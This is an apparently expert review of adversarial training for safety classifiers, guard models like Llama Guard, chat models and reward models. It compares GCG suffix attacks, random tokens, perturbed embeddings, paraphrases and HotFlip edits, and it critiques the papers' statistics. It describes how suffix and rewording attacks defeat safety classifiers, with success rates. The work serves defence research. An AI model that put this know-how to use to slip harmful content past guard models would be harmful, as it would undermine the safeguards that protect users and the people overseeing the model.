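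Howe and colleagues matched compute across model sizes but not between the two attacks. Their published settings allow a rough comparison of how many times each attack ran the classifier. The totals below assume 200 attacked examples per round and the average attack strength over a full run.

| | GCG | RandomToken |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier runs per example, weakest attack | 1,024 | up to 1,024 |
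| Classifier runs per example, strongest attack | 8,192 | up to 2,048 |
| Rounds for the smallest model | 60 | 250 |
| Total for the smallest model | about 55 million | up to 77 million |
| Rounds for a billion-parameter model | 8 | 8 |
| Total for a billion-parameter model | about 7 million | up to 2.5 million |

RandomToken's figures are maximums because it stops as soon as a suffix works. GCG also computes a gradient in each iteration, which adds only about 2% to its total.

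At a billion parameters and above, RandomToken had at most about a third of GCG's search budget, which could partly explain its weaker result there. The smallest models had a similar budget under both recipes, and possibly a larger one with RandomToken. They also failed to reach the target, which suggests that a larger budget alone would not close the gap. For larger models, a run with equal compute would be needed to separate the effects of method and budget.

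Even with equal compute, GCG training would have one advantage, because the test attack was also GCG. The test is a fair measure of protection against GCG, but it is weaker evidence of which training method protects better against attacks that neither classifier has trained on.

### A weak test and a reversed conclusion

The 2024 version reported much better results from training on random tokens. After only four rounds of RandomToken training, GCG's success rate fell below 25% against models with more than 100 million parameters. Against even the best of the smaller models, it was still near 70% after ten rounds. Howe and colleagues suggested that the larger models had learned a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. In the 2025 version, however, small models benefited more than large ones.

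The test used 10 iterations of GCG in 2024 and 128 in 2025. A classifier that has only partly learned to ignore odd suffixes might withstand a short search but fail against a longer one. The training recipe also changed, so the stronger test may not explain the whole reversal. In the 2025 version, Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on simple cues to recognise an attack, so seeing any strange suffix helps them, while large models need more sophisticated examples to improve.

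The second result does not support the idea that random tokens are enough for all sufficiently large classifiers, though a developer relying on the first result might have concluded that they are.

### Other attacks and other positions

Training on GCG carried over well to other attacks that add a suffix. Classifiers of every size that trained on GCG attacks of up to 64 iterations also became more robust to attacks of 128 iterations. They resisted BEAST too, roughly in proportion to how well they resisted GCG. BEAST is the weaker attack, so this transfer is easier than the reverse. In the 2024 experiments, where the training attack had only 10 iterations, a longer attack still succeeded fairly often. On film reviews, after ten rounds of adversarial training, a 30-iteration attack succeeded about half the time against the smaller models and less than 20% of the time against the larger ones.

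In a harder test, Howe and colleagues inserted the ten tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. In a 300-token email, that leaves about 30 ordinary tokens after the attack. Large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the ten tokens came at the beginning, no model size was reliably protected.

A classifier that has learned to discount strange text near the end would produce this pattern. Larger models seem to do this more flexibly, but only near the position they trained on. The prefix result comes from a single seed because that attack takes much more compute. When the start of a text changes, the program has to recompute everything after it instead of reusing stored computations.

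Whether robustness transfers also depends on the task. On Spam, the robustness of classifiers with half a billion parameters transferred to the attack at 90%, but the robustness of a Qwen2.5 classifier of that size did not transfer on Harmless. A result on spam may therefore overstate how well a classifier of the same size would generalise to judging chatbot conversations.

A developer can include several positions in training, but each new position adds to the search, and with an attack such as GCG this takes a lot of extra compute. An attack that needs less compute could cover more positions for the same total. Howe and colleagues didn't test whether covering more positions would make up for weaker examples.

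### When both sides spend more

GCG's success rate rose smoothly as Howe and colleagues gave it more compute, both before and after adversarial training. They describe the relationship with a straight line between the logarithm of the odds of success and the logarithm of attack compute $\kappa$. If $\rho$ is the success rate, this means

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b\,\kappa^a$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the classifier and the task. Doubling the attack compute multiplies the odds by $2^a$. For example, if $a$ were 1, doubling would raise a success rate of 10% to 18%, and one of 50% to 67%.

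On this curve, more compute always helps the attacker, and the classifier never becomes safe. Adversarial training increases the compute an attacker needs to reach each level of success. On Spam, an attack using a millionth of a model's pre-training compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training, and less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% of pre-training compute.

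To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on a single input. If $D$ is the compute spent on adversarial training, the attacker's requirement $A$ grows roughly as

$$A \propto D^s$$

with $s$ below 1 for every model they studied. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who doubled the training compute would force the attacker to spend only 41% more. When both sides double their compute, the attacker gains.

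The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the test attack differed from the training attack. A developer who trains on an approximation of the strong attack always faces this mismatch when an attacker uses the strong attack itself.

Larger models with more adversarial training take more compute to attack. If this trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. Howe and colleagues present that outcome as a possibility, because predicting it means extrapolating beyond the model sizes they tested.

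The training compute is also a one-time total, while the attack compute is for a single input, and an attacker has to use that much again for each new one. But an attacker may need only one success. If each input had a 2% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, an attacker with 50 different inputs would get at least one past the classifier with probability $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

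### How far the tasks are from safety classification

The comparison between GCG and RandomToken training uses spam, film reviews and two word puzzles. These tasks have clear labels that a ten-token suffix rarely changes, which makes them suitable in that respect. Spam filtering also has real adversaries. But none of the four tasks requires a classifier to judge whether a request or an answer is dangerous, which can depend on context, intent and small differences in wording. Canale notes that the results concern one family of models and one family of attacks.

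Harmless is the task closest to content safety, and the classifiers did poorly on it even without an attack. None reached 75% clean accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Even with an attack success rate of zero, they would still get more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

The labels are also harder to defend. In one example pair, a user asks the chatbot why it can't speak English, and both conversations end with the chatbot failing to understand. The dataset labels the second more harmless, apparently because it ends with a polite offer of help. A classifier that changes its answer on such a pair has not made the kind of error that lets a dangerous request through.

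Classifiers with so little margin may also be easier to attack. When Howe and colleagues compared classifiers before adversarial training, they used 10 GCG iterations on spam and film reviews, but only 2 on Harmless. Canale left Harmless out of the reanalysis, so there is no result showing how close training on random tokens comes to training on GCG for a task about harmful content.

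## Classifiers trained on perturbed internal representations

An attacker who replaces a token moves an embedding from one point to another. Developers can approximate this by letting the training attack move each embedding anywhere inside a small ball around its original point. FGM training of toxicity classifiers did this with a single gradient step. Newer methods usually take eight to ten PGD steps, and some perturb hidden states, the vectors that deeper layers compute from the embeddings.

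### What the ball contains and what the search misses

Suppose an embedding has only one coordinate, and the training attack may shift it by any amount $u$ between −1 and 1. The shift raises the classifier's loss by

$$\Delta L(u) = 0.2u + u^2 - 0.8u^3$$

The loss can rise by at most 1.6, at $u = -1$. But if the only real tokens in the ball are at −0.4 and 0.5, the attacker can raise the loss by only 0.13 or 0.25. The worst point in the ball therefore raises the loss more than six times as much as any token swap available to the attacker.

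PGD wouldn't find that point, though. The gradient at the start is 0.2, so the search moves right. Two steps of 0.2 raise the loss by 0.19. Even with any number of further small steps, the search would stop near $u = 0.92$, where the rise is 0.41. If the vocabulary also had a token at −0.95, swapping it in would raise the loss by 1.40, and training on PGD's result would not have prepared the classifier for it. Restarting the search from several random points would help, but each restart repeats all the steps.

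The perturbation balls used in practice may contain no other token's embedding. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) used a radius of 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length for their largest models. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated (perpendicular) directions are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart, or 19 to 28 times the radius. So if this training helps against token attacks, it probably does so without the ball containing the substituted tokens. The attack used in training shifts every token's embedding in the prompt at once, and a model that resists many small shifts may also respond less sharply to a few large ones.

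Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation. They studied simplified transformers that infer a linear rule from examples in their input. The training attack perturbed the embeddings of those examples, and the test attack changed the last few examples, similar to a suffix attack. They proved an upper limit on the error under attack that falls as the training radius grows. But the inputs in their model are vectors that an attacker can shift continuously, not tokens from a fixed list, so the proof doesn't cover the step from continuous changes to real tokens, where the approximation is most doubtful.

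### Chat models trained on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the idea on chat models, which learn to refuse harmful requests instead of labelling them. They used ten gradient steps to change each harmful request's embeddings so that a harmful answer became more likely. They then trained the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. They mainly compared this with R2D2, an earlier method that trains chat models on GCG suffixes. Their method took 20 forward and backward passes to make one training example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and a whole training run took at least 299 times fewer passes.

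The models became much harder to attack with suffixes, though they had not trained on suffix attacks. GCG's success rate against Mistral-7B fell from 87.5% to 17.5%. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. With only 40 requests, the drop for PAIR could be chance ($z$ ≈ 1.5).

As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma model without perturbing the embeddings, and GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. It fell by 52.5 points with ten-step perturbations and by 62.5 with one-step perturbations. One-step training therefore worked at least as well as ten-step training here, without the collapse it can cause in image classifiers, but they tested it only against GCG.

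They also report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to embedding attacks and robustness to GCG, and suggest testing with embedding attacks because it takes less compute. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma, which is too few to justify replacing GCG in tests.

In the same year, Casper and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training, which perturbs hidden states instead of embeddings. The ball surrounds a representation that already combines information from several tokens, so it is even harder to say which real texts, if any, would produce the points in the ball.

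Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combined perturbed embeddings with changes to the text. Their method first rewords a harmful request, for example by adding an innocent pretext, then searches for a perturbation within a ball around the reworded request's embeddings. They tested it on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and counted a request as a failure if any of seven kinds of prompt got a harmful answer. The last column shows how many of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model still answered.

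| Training examples | Paraphrase attack succeeds | GCG succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings of paraphrases (MixAT) | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
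| MixAT plus GCG suffixes | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on perturbed embeddings protected mainly against suffix attacks, and training on paraphrases protected mainly against rewording. Combining them cut the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 67.5% to 15%, too large a drop to be chance even with 40 requests ($z$ ≈ 4.8). Adding GCG suffixes lowered the share to 7.5% but made training take eight times as much compute. That further drop is a difference of three requests, so it may be due to chance.

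Two versions of latent adversarial training did no better in the same tests. At least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests against one version and 52.5% against the other. The second version had lost so much general knowledge that it scored no better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam.

### A chat model that labels its own answers

*STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses perturbed embeddings to train a safety classifier inside a chat model. The model learns to end each response with one token, "safe" or "harm". During training, eight PGD steps perturb the embeddings of a harmful request to push the model to comply and label its answer "safe". If the model does comply, it is trained to output "harm" instead.

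With no defence, suffixes from a generator called AmpleGCG succeeded on 50% of requests to Llama 2, as judged by GPT-4. STShield lowered the rate to 0%. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 with Xhonneux and colleagues' method, which lowered the rate only to 44%. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported a drop from 42.5% to 5% for GCG on Llama 2, so the protection from their method depends heavily on the suffix attack used to test it, and perhaps on training details.

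In Wang and colleagues' training data, the adversarial examples were the only ones labelled "harm". Their ablation removed adversarial training, and the results were identical to having no defence, because a model trained only on "safe" examples will label everything safe. Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is necessary, but the ablation shows only that a classifier needs examples of both classes. To measure what the perturbations add, they would have needed harmful answers obtained in some other way.

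### Gamma-Guard and its adapters

In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked with full-size guard models, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 2 and 3. They used altered texts rather than perturbed embeddings as training attacks, but tried to correct the effect of those attacks inside the model.

Lv and colleagues first compared how Llama Guard processes an original text and an attacked version of it. The attacks added suffixes, replaced words or rewrote sentences. In plots of the embeddings, the attacked texts were already separated from the originals, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Lv and colleagues also decoded the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" from every layer. These were nearly the same for both versions up to layer 27 of 32, then diverged sharply. Attention focused on a few important tokens in the original but was more spread out in the attacked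 text.

Lv and colleagues conclude that noise in the embeddings grows through the network until it changes the verdict, and that it is best to intervene early. This is plausible, but the plots don't establish it. Even a harmless rewording changes the first layer, because different tokens have different embeddings. The verdict may also not yet be decodable from early layers, in which case the two versions would look alike there whatever the attack had done.

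The correction is a small trainable network, called an adapter, placed after the embeddings. It takes an embedding $x$ with 4,096 coordinates, compresses it to 512, expands it again and adds the result to the original:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\, W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x)$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the gate $\gamma$ controls the size of the correction. Training starts with $\gamma$ close to zero, so the guard model initially behaves as it did before. But $\gamma$ can't start at exactly zero, because $W_2$ does. The gradient of each is multiplied by the other, so if both were zero, neither would ever change.

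The adapter's output also adjusts attention in some of the later layers, and a filter smooths rapid changes between neighbouring tokens in the first few layers. The original weights stay frozen. These additions increase the number of parameters by less than 0.1% and the response time by about 2%.

The adversarial fine-tuning used only 600 examples, 300 original texts and 300 attacked ones. It trained the adapted model to match the original guard's verdicts. The published formula doesn't specify which version of an attacked text the original guard receives. It must be the unattacked version, since otherwise training would reproduce the original guard's errors on attacked text.

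### What the rise to 95% measures

Lv and colleagues report that accuracy on attacked texts rose from at most 5% to about 95%. The table gives averages for Llama Guard 3 over their twelve attacks.

| Test set | No defence | STShield | Gamma-Guard | Gamma-Guard on clean texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.8% | 72.2% | 94.2% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2.0% | 69.6% | 92.3% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22.2% | 69.1% | 86.8% | 92% |

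The summary fits BeaverTails, a set of labelled chatbot conversations, better than the other two. Over all three sets, accuracy rose from 9% to 91%. Sentence rewriting remained the hardest kind of attack, and accuracy on AdvBench was 66% and 73% for two such methods. STShield is a weak baseline because Wang and colleagues designed it for chat models, and Lv and colleagues had to adapt it.

The tests were probably not adaptive. Lv and colleagues describe running the twelve attacks but don't mention rerunning them on the adapted guard. The undefended model scored exactly 0% in most columns for BeaverTails and XSTest, as one would expect if the attacks were saved examples that had already fooled it. If so, the 91% shows only that Gamma-Guard handles old attacks, and an attacker who searched for new ones could succeed much more often.

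The training examples also came from the same three benchmarks and broad kinds of attack as the tests, and the paper doesn't describe keeping the test texts out of training. Lv and colleagues didn't compare their method with adapters trained only on clean texts, or with a guard fine-tuned conventionally on the same 600 examples. The gain could therefore come from the adapters, the adversarial examples, or familiarity with the benchmarks.

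Lv and colleagues' main ablation varied how many layers received the attention correction. On five attacks on BeaverTails, correcting only the embeddings gave an average accuracy of 66%. Adding the attention correction to every layer raised this to 96%, compared with 97% for every fifth layer and about 92% for every tenth or fifteenth. The attention correction clearly matters, but the differences between intervals are small enough to be noise. They recommend correcting every fifth layer.

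### Eight points of clean accuracy at a 1% rate of harm

Accuracy on clean texts fell from 100% to 92%. The 100% partly reflects how Lv and colleagues chose the labels. They trusted a label only when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human all agreed, so the test contains no texts that Llama Guard 3 got wrong, and Gamma-Guard could not improve on it. Gamma-Guard made 24 errors on the 300 texts in the three sets, so the true loss on texts like these is probably between 5 and 12 percentage points.

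The effect of those errors depends on whether they are false alarms or missed harmful inputs. Suppose 10,000 of a million inputs are harmful. If all the errors were false alarms, and 8% of harmless inputs triggered one, there would be about 80,000 false alarms. Even if the guard caught every harmful input, only about one in nine flagged inputs would be harmful. If all the errors were missed harmful inputs, an 8% miss rate would mean the guard missed about 800 of the 10,000.

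Lv and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the errors on BeaverTails and XSTest could be misses or false alarms. If half the texts in a test set were harmless and all eight errors per hundred were among them, the false-alarm rate would be 16%. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the eight errors per hundred there must be misses. Gamma-Guard therefore missed some plain harmful requests that the original guard had caught, as Adversarial Prompt Shield did after training on random suffixes.

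### Latent training with a smaller surrogate

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to make latent adversarial training more computationally efficient for classifiers. They trained Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B as classifiers on three of Howe and colleagues' tasks (film reviews, spam and password matching), none of which involves harmful content.

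The training objective adds a clean loss and an adversarial one:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L_\phi(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L_\phi\big(H(x)+\Delta,\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the trainable parameters, $H(x)$ for the hidden states at a chosen layer, and $\Delta$ for the perturbation, which affects only the last 20 tokens. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.

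The search for $\Delta$ takes about two thirds of the compute in each training step. If $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens, a forward pass takes about $2NT$ arithmetic operations (FLOPs). For Pythia, computing the gradient back to the attacked layer takes about $1.6NT$. Each PGD step of the search does both, so eight steps take about $29NT$. The rest of the training step takes $14NT$, with $6NT$ for three more forward passes and $8NT$ for two full backward passes.

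He and colleagues reduce both parts. For the training update, they freeze the model and train only a small correction at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The correction replaces the values of the hidden state $h$ along 64 directions, given by the rows of $R$, with newly computed ones and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. This low-rank defence trains at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model has. It has to cover all of the last 20 tokens. GCG succeeded against Pythia 61% of the time when the defence covered only the final token, compared with 26% when it covered all 20, because attention carried the attack over from the uncorrected tokens.

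For the attack, they run PGD on a surrogate, a copy of the classifier without some of the neurons in its MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process tokens individually). They score each neuron by multiplying its activation $a$ by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and add up the absolute values over a small set of clean texts:

$$s = \sum \left| a \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \right|$$

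The product of a neuron's activation and gradient estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were switched off. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.01 scores 0.02, while one with activation 0.3 and gradient 0.5 scores 0.15 and is more worth keeping. He and colleagues remove the lowest-scoring 25% of neurons to make a surrogate, find the perturbation on it, and apply that perturbation to the full classifier to compute the adversarial loss. The surrogate includes the latest version of the low-rank correction, so the attack changes with the defence during training.

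### What the savings cost

Together, the two changes cut the FLOPs per training step by an average of 29.6% compared with latent adversarial training of all parameters. The reduction was 16% for Llama, 32% for Pythia and 41% for Qwen. Some of Qwen's reduction came from a shorter gradient computation, because He and colleagues attacked a deeper layer than they did when training all parameters. Measured training time fell by 32% for Pythia but only 13% for Qwen.

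The table shows attack success on film reviews, first for GCG and then for random tokens.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97% / 93% | 99% / 98% | 97% / 73% |
| GCG suffixes | 58% / 8% | 35% / 7% | 19% / 5% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8% / 1% | 35% / 3% | 19% / 4% |
| Full latent training | 2% / 0% | 10% / 6% | 14% / 1% |
| Low-rank defence with surrogate | 15% / 5% | 26% / 38% | 33% / 14% |

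Against GCG, the lower-compute method gave 86% of the benefit of full latent training for Llama, 82% for Qwen and 77% for Pythia. Clean accuracy was between 94% and 98%. With 100 test texts, the loss of robustness is statistically significant for all three models ($z$ of about 3), though each result seems to come from a single training run.

Full latent training is itself an approximation, so training on GCG suffixes would be a more natural baseline. On film reviews, latent training did better than GCG training and used between a fifth and a twentieth of the compute. But the GCG training lasted only four to seven rounds, and He and colleagues acknowledge that more rounds might improve it.

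The results were different on the other two tasks, which He and colleagues tested only on Pythia. On spam, GCG succeeded 11% of the time after GCG training and 29% after full latent training. On password matching, the rates were 4% and 88%, compared with 92% for the undefended classifier. Full latent training therefore gave about 79% of the benefit of GCG training on spam, and only 5% on password matching. He and colleagues point out that the password texts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix changes the input much more than the perturbations in training did. The GCG-trained classifiers also had an advantage, because their training attacks started from the same pool of texts as the tests.

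### The surrogate's own effect

The full method differs from full latent training in both the surrogate and the low-rank defence, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. To separate the two effects, He et al. also trained the low-rank defence on perturbations from the unpruned model. These are GCG's success rates against Pythia.

| Trainable part | Model used for the attack | Film reviews | Spam |
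|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | Full model | 14% | 29% |
| Low-rank correction | Full model | 26% | 26% |
| Low-rank correction | 25% of MLP neurons removed | 33% | 8% |
| Low-rank correction | 50% of MLP neurons removed | 89% | 76% |

On film reviews, the low-rank defence accounts for 12 points of the 19-point loss and the surrogate for the other 7, which could be due to chance ($z$ ≈ 1.1). On spam, the surrogate seems to have helped by 18 points, more than sampling noise in the test would explain. He et al. suggest that pruning removed irrelevant neurons and gave PGD a cleaner direction to follow. Variation between training runs could also explain the gain, and repeating the runs would help distinguish the two explanations.

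The low-rank defence may be able to avoid much of its loss of robustness by correcting more directions. On Llama, GCG's success rate was 94% when the correction covered 4 directions, 56% with 32 and 15% with 64. The rate was still falling at 64, the largest number in the comparison.

The protection depends heavily on which neurons are removed and how many. Training on perturbations made by removing a random 25% achieved almost nothing, as GCG still had a 95% success rate on film reviews. Removing half the neurons by score was nearly as bad. A developer who removes slightly too many could lose most of the protection without being able to tell from clean accuracy, which stayed at 97% on film reviews with half the neurons removed.

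Using the surrogate is a considerable risk for a modest saving in compute. He and colleagues estimate that it saves about 20% of the compute per step, though their compute formulas imply nearer 15% for Pythia. By those formulas, running six PGD steps instead of eight on the full model would save about 21%. They didn't report that comparison, so it is unclear whether using the surrogate is better than stopping the attack earlier.

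### Random tokens against a short GCG search

Random tokens succeeded 38% of the time against the Qwen classifier trained with a lower-compute version of latent training, compared with 26% for GCG. According to He and colleagues, random suffixes may exploit a tendency to label negative reviews positive, which the training perturbations did not expose. Full latent training reduced the random-token attack's success rate to 6%, so the weakness comes from the lower-compute version or its settings, not from latent training in general.

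The result also means that GCG missed many suffixes that would have worked. He and colleagues ran a new GCG search on each finished classifier, including the low-rank correction, so the test was adaptive. But they ran only ten iterations, the same weak test that Howe and colleagues used in 2024. A longer search could raise all the GCG success rates here, and might raise some more than others.

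## Scoring models trained on random edits, gradient-guided edits and inserted text

The Pythia experiments compared random tokens with GCG, but both attacks add ten tokens to a text and leave the rest unchanged. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared more varied attacks. They trained models on random typing errors, gradient-guided token swaps, perturbed embeddings, inserted text or paraphrases. They then tested each model against several attacks, including one that no model had trained on.

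A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query. A reranker processes the query together with each of the retriever's top 100 passages to improve their order. A reward model scores a chatbot's response to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chatbots to give responses that people prefer. None of these models is a safety classifier. They output a score without a threshold, so they fail when they score an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, or a worse response above a better one.

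Reward models are similar to judges, because both rate another model's responses and harmlessness is part of what people prefer. In one test case, a user asks for a guide to building a racial slur generator. The reward model should score a refusal above a response that complies, and the attack succeeds if an edited version of the compliant response scores higher than the refusal. But the test prompts also cover factual accuracy, maths and following instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges.

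### Making the training examples

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, one that people chose ($y_c$) and one that they rejected ($y_r$). If $s$ is the model's score, ordinary training minimises

$$L_{\text{base}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead.

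Tamber and colleagues added an altered version of each response to the training data. Random edits scramble letters, insert symbols, and repeat or reorder words. HotFlip edits use Ebrahimi and colleagues' gradient-based estimate to replace tokens with others predicted to raise the score. For inserted text, a language model inserts an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, into the response. The researchers made each altered version in a single step, without searching for the most damaging one.

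An altered response $y'$ should not outscore its original $y$, and a squared hinge penalty enforces this:

$$L = L_{\text{base}} + w \, \max\big(0,\; s(x,y') - s(x,y)\big)^2$$

Suppose the original scores 1.2. If the altered version scores 1.5, the penalty is $0.09\,w$, where the weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. If the altered version scores 0.9, the penalty is zero.

The penalty works in only one direction, so a reward model could avoid it by giving a low score to any text with typing errors, a shortcut like the one in Zhu and colleagues' toxicity classifiers. The robustness tests wouldn't reveal this, because they count only altered texts that score too high.

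For retrievers and rerankers, Tamber and colleagues also trained against an attack that copies the query into an irrelevant passage. Here they penalized the model when it scored the altered passage above a relevant one.

One method perturbs the embeddings and leaves the text unchanged. Tamber and colleagues call it PGD, but it takes only one gradient step from a random start, as in Wong and colleagues' one-step training. Training then minimises the sum of the loss on the clean input and the loss at the perturbed point. Another method uses Google's Gemma 3 to paraphrase each response, and training penalises any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase, whichever is higher.

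The combined method applies the embedding perturbation to every text and also alters each text with one of random edits, HotFlip edits or inserted text, chosen at random. It leaves out paraphrases, which had done little to improve robustness.

### The reward models under attack

The reward models are fine-tuned versions of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Tamber and colleagues tested them on 100 prompts, each with one good response and three worse ones. They chose only prompts on which every model ranked the good response highest before the attack. They attacked each worse response separately, making 300 attacks per model.

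The test attacks are far stronger than the training attacks. They use a beam search, which edits a text step by step and keeps the best 16 versions at each step. It tries 16 edits of each version for up to 512 steps, so it can score up to 131,072 versions of one response. One of the searches uses swaps proposed by a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context. None of the scoring models was trained on such swaps.

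The next table shows the results at medium training strength, the setting with the lowest loss on held-out data. Each cell for an editing attack gives the success rate and the average number of edits, counting failed attacks as 512 edits. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response raised its score.

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip edits | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
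|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% / 98 | 95.3% / 94 | 99.3% / 49 | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% / 256 | 88.0% / 176 | 96.0% / 71 | 1.79% |
| HotFlip edits | 73.7% / 226 | 68.3% / 258 | 97.0% / 76 | 2.04% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0% / 148 | 92.7% / 123 | 98.0% / 66 | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% / 163 | 92.0% / 142 | 97.7% / 74 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% / 128 | 94.0% / 118 | 98.7% / 61 | 2.23% |
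| Combined | 62.7% / 276 | 64.7% / 272 | 97.0% / 83 | 0.03% |

Average accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks stayed between 62.7% and 63.4%, compared with 63.3% for the base model, so none of the methods noticeably reduced accuracy on clean text.

The language-model swaps were the hardest to resist, and they don't require access to the model's gradients. But some of their successes may not be classifier errors. In the slur-generator example, 195 swaps left the first five steps of the guide intact but added sentences about preventing harm and about racist content being illegal. The edited response was arguably better than the original, though still worse than a refusal. Successes from random and HotFlip edits are easier to interpret because those edits mostly produce gibberish.

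### How far random edits go against HotFlip

Training on random edits uses no gradient to choose the edits. Its share of the benefit of HotFlip training, against the HotFlip search, depends on the measure. In average edits and in attack success, the shares are

$$\frac{176-94}{258-94} \approx 50\%, \qquad \frac{95.3-88.0}{95.3-68.3} \approx 27\%$$

The shares differ because the average reflects both longer successful attacks and more failed ones. Excluding failed attacks, the average is about 73 edits for the base model, 130 after training on random edits and 140 after training on HotFlip edits. Training on random edits therefore lengthened successful attacks almost as much as training on HotFlip edits did, but prevented far fewer attacks from succeeding. This comparison slightly favors random edits, because the HotFlip average excludes more of the difficult texts.

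The hinge penalty probably explains part of HotFlip's advantage. A random edit that lowers the score adds nothing to the penalty, so the model learns nothing from it. HotFlip searches for edits that raise the score, so more of its examples should produce a penalty. Both methods used the same weight at medium strength ($w = 0.5$).

HotFlip training also transferred better. Against the search over random edits, it reduced attack success by about 75% as much as training on random edits did, and increased the number of edits by 81% as much.

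Both methods worked much better at high strength, where the HotFlip search succeeded 70.0% of the time after training on random edits and 42.0% after training on HotFlip edits. The average number of edits was 281 after random-edit training and 382 after HotFlip training. Random edits gave 65% of the benefit of HotFlip training when measured by number of edits, and 47% when measured by attack success. The two models' clean accuracies were 63.6% and 62.8%, so a developer concerned about attacks would have little reason to stop at medium strength.

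These shares are relative to what a one-step approximation achieved, since HotFlip training didn't use the beam search. Nobody trained a reward model on the full search because it would take too much compute. The search took about 24 hours on one graphics card for 300 responses. At that rate, attacking one response from each of the roughly 72,000 training pairs in one of the two datasets would take 5,760 hours, while the whole combined training run took 36 hours. If training on the full search would have worked better than one-step HotFlip, the true share for random edits is lower than the figures above.

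### Better baselines for the gain

The model trained on paraphrases is a useful rough control because it also saw an extra version of every response, but nobody had searched for damaging versions. The HotFlip search needed 118 edits on average against this model and 94 against the base model. With the paraphrase model as the baseline instead of the base model, the share for random edits falls from 50% to 41%, and the share in attack success falls from 27% to 23%.

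Results for individual models also vary. At the three strengths of paraphrase training, the averages were 124, 118 and 91 edits, with no sign that more training helped. Chance variation between training runs could therefore account for much of the result for perturbed embeddings at medium strength (123 edits), but not plausibly for much of the result for HotFlip training (258 edits).

More ordinary data may achieve as much as adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues also attacked Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models whose developers trained them on 26 million preference pairs, apparently without adversarial examples. Against the 3-billion-parameter version, which starts from the same Llama model, the HotFlip search succeeded 68.3% of the time and needed 308 edits on average, so this version is at least as robust as the medium-strength HotFlip model. The 8-billion-parameter version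 was less robust. The search succeeded against it 88.0% of the time and needed 166 edits on average, so neither size nor a large dataset guarantees robustness. Still, a developer with access to far more labelled data could try training on it before trying adversarial training.

### Rerankers and retrievers

Against the HotFlip search at medium strength, HotFlip training had a similar advantage over training on random edits for rerankers but no advantage for retrievers.

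| Model | No adversarial training | Random edits | HotFlip edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 95.3% / 94 | 88.0% / 176 | 68.3% / 258 |
| Reranker | 97.9% / 62 | 95.2% / 106 | 88.3% / 178 |
| Retriever | 100% / 16 | 100% / 20 | 100% / 18 |

For the reranker, training on random edits gave 38% of the benefit of HotFlip training when measured by the number of edits an attack needed, and 28% when measured by attack success. For the retriever, random edits did better than HotFlip training, but by only two edits, and every attack still succeeded. High-strength training raised the averages only to 24 and 22 edits.

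Saying that "random edits delivered 186% of the benefit" would be correct for the retriever, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a defence. The share is informative only when the stronger method provides a substantial benefit.

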